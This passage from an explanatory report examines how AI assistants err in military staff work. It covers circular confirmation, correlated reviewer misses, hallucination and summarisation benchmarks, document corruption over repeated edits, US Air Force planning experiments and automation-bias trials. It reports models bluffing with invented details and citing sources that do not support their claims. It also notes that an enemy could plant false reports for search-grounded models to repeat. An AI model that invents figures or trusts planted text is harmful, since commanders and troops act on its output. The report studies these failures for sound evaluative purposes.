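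The executive officer then circulates the report for comment. The engineers assume that the intelligence section got the depth from a patrol. The analyst assumes that the engineers would object if the figure were wrong. Nobody objects, and the executive officer takes this as agreement. Several sections have now seen the figure, and each can honestly believe that another checked it, but none did. A written rule doesn't necessarily prevent this. The technology site Ars Technica had covered the risks of AI tools for years and had its own policy on using them, but it still published fabricated quotations. *The Risk of AI*, from What's New in Publishing, reproduces the statement in which the site's editor-in-chief acknowledged the fabricated quotations.

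Meanwhile, the logistics officer plans the supply routes and writes in the logistics estimate that trucks can cross at the ford. The estimate doesn't cite the intelligence report, because everyone on the staff already has it.

For the decision briefing, a planner fits all the crossing sites onto one slide. The planner marks the ford with a green box and the words "Ford: trucks yes", and cites the intelligence report and the logistics estimate. The planner leaves out "in dry weather" for lack of space, although it has been raining for two days.

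The commander chooses the course of action that uses the ford. The order reads, "Supply trucks cross at the ford from 0400." Orders leave out most of the evidence behind them, because the people who carry them out need to know what to do. A battalion officer can't tell from this order that it depends on a depth figure, let alone where the figure came from, so nobody will compare the figure with the river until a truck driver reaches the ford.

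Almost every change was ordinary staff work. People shortened a sentence, used the standard headings and gave each item one line. These habits help a headquarters when the original sentence is right, but they also remove anything that might have shown it was wrong.

### When a copy counts as confirmation

The logistics officer took the claim from the intelligence report, so the slide has only one source, although it appears to have two. This is circular confirmation, in which a second document repeats the first and a reader counts it as independent support.

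A planner who mistakes a copied report for independent confirmation can become much too confident. Suppose the planner starts with even odds that trucks can use the ford, and a favourable report is four times as likely to appear if they can as if they can't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. An independent second report of the same quality would raise them to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If the second report is a copy, the right figure is still 80 percent, but a planner who doesn't know it's a copy will be 94 percent sure. If the first report was a guess that the assistant would have made however deep the water was, neither report is evidence and the odds should still be even.

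Staffs had this problem long before chat assistants, but search grounding gives false statements another way to spread. Once the intelligence report is on the brigade's shared drive, an assistant can retrieve it. The next officer who asks about the ford will get 0.7 metres with a link to an official brigade document. The link works, and the passage supports the answer. To find the error, the officer would have to ask where the report's author got the figure, which the report doesn't show.

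PPC Land's *The AI Slop Loop* describes the same process on the public web, where AI search tools pick up false advice about search engines and repeat it. Each repetition makes the advice look better supported, until nobody can trace it to its origin. Instructions to the model may not stop this. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that telling small search-grounded models to abstain from answering failed when the retrieved text was misleading. The tests used passages with false names planted in them, and an assistant that has retrieved the brigade's own mistaken report is in roughly the same position.

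### What two reviewers are worth

How much a review helps depends on how many errors a draft contains, how many each reviewer catches and whether the reviewers miss the same ones. The following figures are invented to show how these factors interact.

If a document contains 40 factual statements, each with a 3 percent chance of being wrong, it will have an average of 40 × 0.03, or 1.2, errors. The chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 percent. If a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, each statement has a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong after review.

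| Review | Expected surviving errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 70% |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 0.48 | 38% |
| Two such reviewers who catch the same errors | 0.48 | 38% |
| Two whose misses partly overlap (correlation 0.3) | 0.28 | 24% |
| Two whose misses are independent | 0.19 | 17.5% |

The rows for two reviewers follow from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied to pairs of AI models judging the same claims. It works equally well for people. If the reviewers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

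*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1−*m*₁)*m*₂(1−*m*₂)).

If two checkers each miss 40 percent of false claims, the share that both miss is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 16 percent when the misses are independent and 40 percent when they are identical. Overlap matters even more, proportionally, when the checkers are more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues calculate that checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent are both wrong on 0.5 percent of false claims if their errors are independent, and on up to 5 percent if their errors overlap completely.

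Two officers with the same training and no access to the source are likely to catch and miss many of the same errors in a report. Both will question a ford listed as 70 metres deep, but they will pass one listed as 0.7 metres deep even if that figure is wrong. A second review by a similar officer therefore adds less than it seems to. A sergeant who has waded across the ford adds much more, even if the sergeant reads carelessly.

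The calculation assumes that each statement is right or wrong independently of the others, that every error is equally easy to catch, and that reviewers correct what they find without adding mistakes. Real errors tend to cluster, because an assistant that has retrieved the wrong survey may get every sentence about the ford wrong. For the same average number of errors, clustering means fewer faulty documents, with more errors in each. Some errors are also harder to catch than others, which makes reviewers tend to miss the same ones even if they work separately. The table also counts all errors equally, so a wrong page number has the same weight as a wrong depth that can sink a truck.

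### Why a better model helps less than expected

Suppose a new model lowers the error rate in a 40-statement document from 3 percent to 1 percent. If a single reviewer still catches 60 percent of errors, the expected number that survive falls from 0.48 to 0.16. But a reviewer who has read dozens of clean drafts is likely to read the next one faster, and the errors that remain may be the more plausible ones. If the catch rate falls to 20 percent, the expected number of surviving errors is 40 × 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.32, which is only one third lower than before even though the model makes two thirds fewer errors.

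The reviewer is badly placed to notice this. The reviewer found an average of 0.72 errors per document with the old model and 0.08 with the new one, or about one error in every twelve or thirteen documents, so the new model appears to the reviewer to be nine times better.

The fall to 20 percent is an assumption, and only experiments can show how far catch rates drop. The better model is still an improvement in this example, because even if the reviewer caught nothing, 0.40 errors would survive, which is fewer than 0.48. That improvement disappears if the staff uses the time it saves to write 50 percent more documents, because 1.5 × 0.32 is 0.48.

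### Human staffs make mistakes too

Officers made factual errors long before they had chat assistants. People apparently made seven of the eight false statements in the Birmingham police report, and outdated records reportedly led to the Minab strike. A good model may well write a more accurate summary than a tired captain. If so, a rule that treats only the model's drafts with suspicion would be hard to defend.

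Error rates are only part of the comparison. An officer who doesn't know the depth of a ford will usually leave a blank or send someone to measure it. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, but add that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school. An officer who invents a depth knows that it is invented and risks a career if anyone finds out. Reviewers have come to rely on officers' reluctance to invent details, so they take a decimal point or a survey date as a sign that somebody looked something up. A model can supply both without a source.

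More errors get through review when an officer uses a model to produce more documents, even if the model is as accurate as the officer. Suppose an officer who used to write two estimates a day now produces ten, and 0.48 errors survive review in each. The number of surviving errors rises from about one a day to nearly five. That assumes reviewers give each document as much attention as before, which is unlikely if the same number of reviewers must check five times as many documents.

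People's mistakes also tend to differ. One analyst misreads a manifest and another a map, so comparing their work may expose both errors. If every section uses the same assistant, an engineer and an analyst can ask about the ford separately, get the same wrong answer and appear to confirm each other. The assistant's pure guesses will often vary, as the three expansions of PGGB did, and that disagreement is a useful warning. Errors that come from a shared source or a common misconception in the training text are more likely to match.

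Buying a different company's assistant for each section would help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71, which answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that, by one method of measurement, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. By another method, that share rose slightly.

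Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the overlap in errors for open questions, which have many more possible wrong answers. Human staffs also share errors, because officers attend the same schools and read the same reports, and confirmation bias can lead a whole force into the same error, as it did in Birmingham. But the inspectors there could still ask the Dutch commanders, who had seen the events themselves.

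## Tests of how accurately models summarise, cite and plan

How often a model makes mistakes depends heavily on the task. The best models of late 2026 rarely invent an answer to a short factual question. But models tested earlier that year cited real sources for claims the sources didn't support, and damaged documents they edited many times. The main public evidence on planning is a series of US Air Force experiments in which the best software outscored human officers on problems outside the officers' usual training.

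### Short factual questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and models must answer from what they learned in training. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, rather than refusals, among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The overall score deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues called for.

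In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 percent. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. In its latest ranking, Artificial Analysis gives two versions of Google's Gemini 4 a rate of 4 percent. A model with that rate that knew half the answers would make two false statements per hundred questions. The best accuracy has also risen, from 57 percent for GPT-5.5 in an earlier 2026 ranking to 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis has revised the test, which may explain part of the change but probably not most of it.

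A model can have a low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks just behind Gemini 4, at 8 percent, presumably because it declines most of the questions it can't answer, which is likely to be a lot. A staff officer needs a model that both answers correctly and declines when it can't, but different models currently lead on these two measures.

### The Pentagon's claim about search

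In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), said that grounding the model in Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable" and that it "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but gave no figures.

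The second claim is fair for simple questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that a version of GPT-5 with web search answers 95.1 percent of SimpleQA's short questions correctly. That is close to the maximum, because an estimated 3 percent of the test's answers are faulty. The two smaller OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on the same test got fewer than a quarter right.

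Fan and colleagues built a harder test from 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer programming. They used a second model to generate two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program then sampled up to five claims from each answer, opened the cited pages and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it. For programming questions, it instead counted answers that used software packages or functions that don't exist.

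| Share of hallucinations | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | The same with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29 percent for GPT-5.2. It did not help one of the models on legal cases or the other on programming. These figures are approximate because the judging program disagreed with human annotators on about 12 percent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The two annotators disagreed with each other on 7.5 percent.

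For research papers, search removed most bad references but left many claims that the cited source did not support. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 39 to 7 percent for Claude and from 28 to 6 percent for GPT-5.2. The share of unsupported claims fell only to 30 percent for Claude and 52 percent for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues attribute much of this to PDF files. The models could not open these files from the search results, so they cited the right paper and then supplied details they had not read.

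Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, so an officer who asks for the capital of a country will see far fewer errors than this. But much of the difficulty came from obscure facts, and staff work is full of them. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the models tended to decline to answer when asked about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, but to guess about real, little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually learned a little about a real item, enough to make a guess worthwhile. If the same holds for bridges, an assistant is more likely to guess about a minor bridge than about one that doesn't exist.

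Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers in the same conversation. Outside programming, the hallucination rate tended to rise as a conversation went on.

Fan and colleagues did not test Gemini with search, because their judging program could not open the links it returned. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* summarises the nearest figures, which come from Google's own FACTS tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent on questions it had to answer from memory and 83.8 percent on questions it could search the web to answer. GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7 percent. The two sets contained different questions, so the gap between scores doesn't measure the effect of search, but Gemini's gap of 7.4 points gives no sign of a dramatic effect.

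These tests therefore support the Pentagon's wording for simple lookups and invented references. On claims that require close reading of a source, the benefit ranged from large to none, and no result came close to ensuring reliability. None of the tests used Gemini for Government. Gemini 4 is a better reason for optimism than search, since it reached its 4 percent rate without looking anything up.

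### Summaries

Summarising a document that an officer supplies ought to be easier, because the document already contains the information the model needs. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, a test in which a language model checks summaries and answers for content that the supplied articles don't support. The researchers guide the checking model with examples of errors that people have marked in other models' responses to the same articles. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.9 percent. Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models.

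FaithJudge measures what a summary adds to its source, so a summary could get a clean result and still omit a vital caveat, such as the conditions on the bridge's 40-ton limit.

A larger study looked at summaries of the news, which staffs also ask assistants to write. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concluded that assistants routinely misrepresent news in every language and country tested. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies, including outdated information.

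Much of the 45 percent consists of missing or misleading attributions, though people often quote it as if nearly half the answers were false. The 20 percent is the better guide to factual error, and one answer in five is still a lot for a morning briefing. The EBU also reported improvements since a BBC study earlier in 2025, and the assistants have changed again since October of that year.

In the EBU study, Gemini did worst of the four assistants, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. Yet two Gemini models had the lowest hallucination rates on the FaithJudge poster. The tasks probably explain the difference. In FaithJudge the model received the article, while in the EBU study the assistant had to answer questions about current events and attribute its answers properly. If so, an officer will get a more reliable summary by uploading the relevant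 reports than by asking an assistant what has been reported.

### Documents that go through many edits

After someone drafts a staff document, other staff sections usually add to it, someone reorganises it, and the operations officer asks for a different format. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens when a model does all of this editing and nobody reviews the result.

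The three Microsoft researchers took real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation, and gave models pairs of instructions that cancel each other out, so that error-free editing would restore the original. For example, a model had to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back into one ledger in date order. The researchers used software written for each field to compare the result with the original. It ignored harmless changes, such as writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms, but penalised errors, such as changing 200 grams to 800 grams. Each document went through ten of these round trips, or twenty edits.

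After two edits, the best three models preserved between 94 and 97 percent of a document, by the researchers' score. After twenty, Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 71.5 percent. On average, the 19 models lost about half of a document. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for unsupervised work in a field if it preserved at least 98 percent. Gemini, the best model, met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Most models met it only with documents written in the programming language Python.

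About 80 percent of the total loss came from sudden failures, in which a model completed several rounds almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points in one. For Gemini, 6.5 percent of documents had suffered at least one such failure after two edits, and 38.1 percent after twenty. An officer who checks the first few edits and finds no errors therefore has little assurance about the later ones. The stronger models also tended to alter content rather than delete it. Readers will probably overlook a changed number in a table that looks complete, though they may notice a missing paragraph.

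Several conditions that are normal in a headquarters made the results worse. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 percent of documents of about 750 words but only 59.9 percent of documents ten times as long. Its score rose from 71.5 to 77.8 percent when the researchers removed related files that it didn't need. Giving it basic tools to read and write files and run code lowered its score slightly. Splitting, merging and sorting whole documents caused more problems than small local changes. Staffs often split and merge documents, such as when they divide an order into annexes or combine the sections' estimates for a briefing.

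This is a severe test. Half of the edits undo earlier ones, which few officers would request, and a real staff would usually notice some damage before the twentieth edit. Models have also improved quickly at it. GPT-4o preserved 14.7 percent of a document after twenty edits, while GPT-5.4, released about 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, preserved 71.5 percent. Models from late 2026 probably do better still.

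### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared how well people and software plan in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants are mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. They plan in minutes and work on a much narrower problem than the brigade's river crossing.

At DASH 2 in July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. The War Department's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* described the software's accuracy in the first results as "on par with human performance". Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

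In September, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force was more reserved. He told reporters that the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff needed about 16 minutes for three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold advantage in speed per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, had put the advantage at sixteen-fold. The two men may have been timing different things, but the software was much faster by either figure.

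The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather, which only someone who knows the weapon would object to. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a participating captain said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, although Ohlund said one correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

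The general's remarks are compatible with the claim of parity with humans, since people make unworkable plans too. The larger difficulty is the number of options. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 70 percent were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need nearly 17 hours to read what the software wrote in one hour. The tools did rank their recommendations, so nobody would have to read them all, but a battle manager who reads only the top few depends on the ranking being right.

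The most quoted figures now come from DASH 3, held in September 2025. Teams from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on full courses of action, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans passed. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations.

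If each of the software's plans has an independent 3 percent chance of being unworkable, a commander who receives ten of them has about a 26 percent chance of getting at least one bad plan. With three plans from people, each with a 48 percent chance of being workable, that chance is 89 percent. On these numbers the software is clearly better, even though its list is longer.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, put them under stress and given them an hour. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The participants and the software both received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered them. The company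 with the 97 percent tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative text so that its software could use them. A staff that pastes in documents as they arrive from the division will not have done this. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The 97 percent is also the best tool's result, which the Air Force compared with typical human performance. It would have been more informative to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with typical human performance. The improvement since DASH 2 is also weak evidence that the tools handle clouds better. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. This may not have tested the kind of mistake the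 general had described.

It is unclear how much of this concerns language models. The Air Force kept the companies anonymous, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains how the 97 percent tool worked. Ohlund's warning that language models may not know military jargon suggests that some teams used them. Raft announced in Defense and Munitions that the software it used at an earlier DASH event included large language models. These systems were purpose-built and worked from data that people had checked, so an officer can't judge from the results how good a plan from a general chat assistant will be.

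The experiments continued in 2026 but produced less evidence on accuracy. After a May event that combined several tools, Ohlund reported "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" but said that the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In July, teams again built tools to generate courses of action. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said that the series is moving towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make it harder for judges to agree on which plans are viable.

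### Other work on courses of action

Early trials showed mainly that language models could produce plans quickly. One system, COA-GPT, took a mission description in text or images and returned courses of action within seconds. Evidence on quality has come more slowly. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a design for South Korea's forces and note that public evaluations of complete systems remain limited because armies and their suppliers keep the details secret.

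Companies publish favourable numbers. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, cites the company's work with US commands in the Pacific and Europe. It gives the time saved but no measure of the plans' quality.

In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) measured how well models did a related staff task, writing reports on the results of simulated battles. Their system divided each report into smaller jobs, told the model to check its own work and used separate software for calculations and charts. Three people gave its reports average scores of 7.2 to 9.0 out of 10, compared with 5.4 to 8.3 for reports that the same models wrote in a single step. Dividing up the work seems to have helped, especially with the more complicated reports.

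Accuracy made up only 30 percent of the score, and an attractive layout made up 20 percent. A report with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would get 7.3, which is higher than some of the averages the system's real reports received. The scheme rewards polish, which makes wrong numbers easier to believe, although no sensible evaluator would give full marks for practicality to a report full of wrong numbers.

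### Secret, changing and deceptive information

Designers of factual tests need questions whose answers don't change. SimpleQA's rules require this, and Fan and colleagues used papers and medical guidelines from 2023 or earlier so that the models would have had a chance to learn them. But a brigade needs current facts, such as whether a bridge is standing this morning. A model's score on stable facts may be a poor guide to how it handles an April flood report that contradicts a March survey of the bridge.

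Most of the tests also used public information, so the results for web search are weak evidence of how well models answer questions that depend on a staff's own files. Tests that supplied the documents, such as FaithJudge, are closer to that task, but their articles were not full of unit abbreviations and grid references. The DASH experiments used unclassified approximations of real weapons data because clearing new software for the classified networks could have taken months.

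*HalluWorld* (2026) provides indirect evidence on how models might cope with false information planted by an enemy. It placed a dozen models in small artificial worlds, including grid maps and chess games, where the researchers knew every fact. The leading models almost always reported correctly what they had directly observed. They did worse at remembering earlier observations and at predicting what an action would cause, and planners need to do both. When a statement in the world conflicted with what a model had observed, the models consistently relied on the statement. These worlds are very different from a battlefield, but an enemy could try to exploit the same tendency by planting a false report that a bridge is intact.

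Measuring rare errors takes many independent trials. If testers see no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. Henley does not say how many problems DASH 3 used. If it used 20, as DASH 2 did, finding no hallucinations would still be consistent with a rate of up to 14 percent of problems. Thousands of solutions to the same 20 problems would not lower that limit much, because one misread spreadsheet can spoil every solution to a problem. To show that serious errors occur less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers would need about 30,000 independent tasks without a serious error.

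A score also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. Most factual tests would count the chatbot's finding about the Chinese ship as one wrong answer. In the DASH experiments, an unworkable plan lowered a percentage but was never flown. In an operation, the harm would have depended on whether a battle manager with 19 other problems on the screen noticed the clouds.

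## Experiments on how well people catch a model's errors

People often follow wrong advice from a machine, even when they have the skill to spot the error. The best recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in a chatbot's advice and measured how much worse doctors did. Experience helped in several studies, but even very experienced doctors followed a lot of bad advice. Evidence on soldiers is much more limited, and the main military experiment had cadets identify aircraft rather than review documents.

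### Earlier research

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who monitored automated systems missed problems that the systems failed to flag and acted on the systems' wrong advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed both errors to the way people divide their attention. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine incidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences, and warn that the bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

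*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied the question in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. The version published in 2024 reported that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little followed it too readily, an effect that levelled off among those who knew most. Few participants were experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions on AI correctly.

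In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They designed one business problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong, because the answer depended on details in interview notes that changed the meaning of a spreadsheet. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those who worked without AI. The AI users did better on tasks within the model's ability.

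### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference material. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the patients.

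The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to read the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14 points are an average over six patient cases, only three of which included flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

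Trials that leave the model's advice unaltered have had more favourable results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In the second, on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. These results are compatible with the Pakistani trial, because an assistant can raise the average score and still lead some doctors into mistakes they would not have made alone.

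*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign of automation bias. To look for traces of the chatbot's assessments in doctors' notes, researchers tried to train software to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The software did little better than chance, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But this test would probably miss a single wrong fact that a doctor had copied into an otherwise normal note.

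### Whether expertise protects

The clearest figures on experience come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
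|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a supervisor could not have told from those cases who would resist a wrong one. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower than when the suggestion was right. The AI system was fake and offered only a category on a scale, so the experiment did not test how people respond to persuasive text.

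Smaller studies found similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents with risk estimates from a language model and found that seniority was strongly protective, although the size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is hard to check.

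The finding about non-specialists matters most for a headquarters. A brigade commander has far more experience than the captain who drafted the engineer annex, but that experience is in command, so the commander is a non-specialist when checking the load limit of a bridge.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

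In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include rounds where the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). This is sensible if the description is honest. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. The Pentagon told staff when it announced GenAI.mil that search grounding would make the outputs reliable, and officers who respond to such assurances as the cadets did will check less.

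Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment could not test this. In their statistical analysis, participants' background in AI made no significant difference to whether they followed wrong advice. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Other evidence that training helps people catch a model's errors is weak. All the doctors in the Pakistan trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that this training does not remove the problem, but it cannot show whether the training reduces it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from AI help if they also receive AI training. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same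 flawed advice to trained and untrained officers.

### Rejecting correct output

A reviewer can also do harm by striking out a correct figure. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. Taken at face value, these rates would make undue distrust a much larger problem than undue trust.

The figure, 229 of 516 cadet trials, is probably far too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, so the 516 seem to be nearly all of them. The AI was right in about half, or 258. For the figure to be right, cadets would have had to reject correct advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes cadets who gave the right answer at first, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. The researchers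 caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

People do sometimes distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a JAMA article of August 2026 which argues that human review can lower accuracy. The article cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together. Collaboration improved results where the people were better than the model and worsened them where the model was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using it had a median of 76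 percent. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous medical AI, and nearly all of its data come from written or simulated cases.

The same article reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among experts. This distrust may also be why they resist bad advice, since a radiologist who relies on their own reading will ignore the machine whether it is right or wrong. Whether this helps depends on whether the expert or the model knows more. A model might well be better than a tired captain at finding a contradiction between two annexes, but it has no advantage in judging the depth of a ford that nobody has measured.

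### When people stop saying "I don't know"

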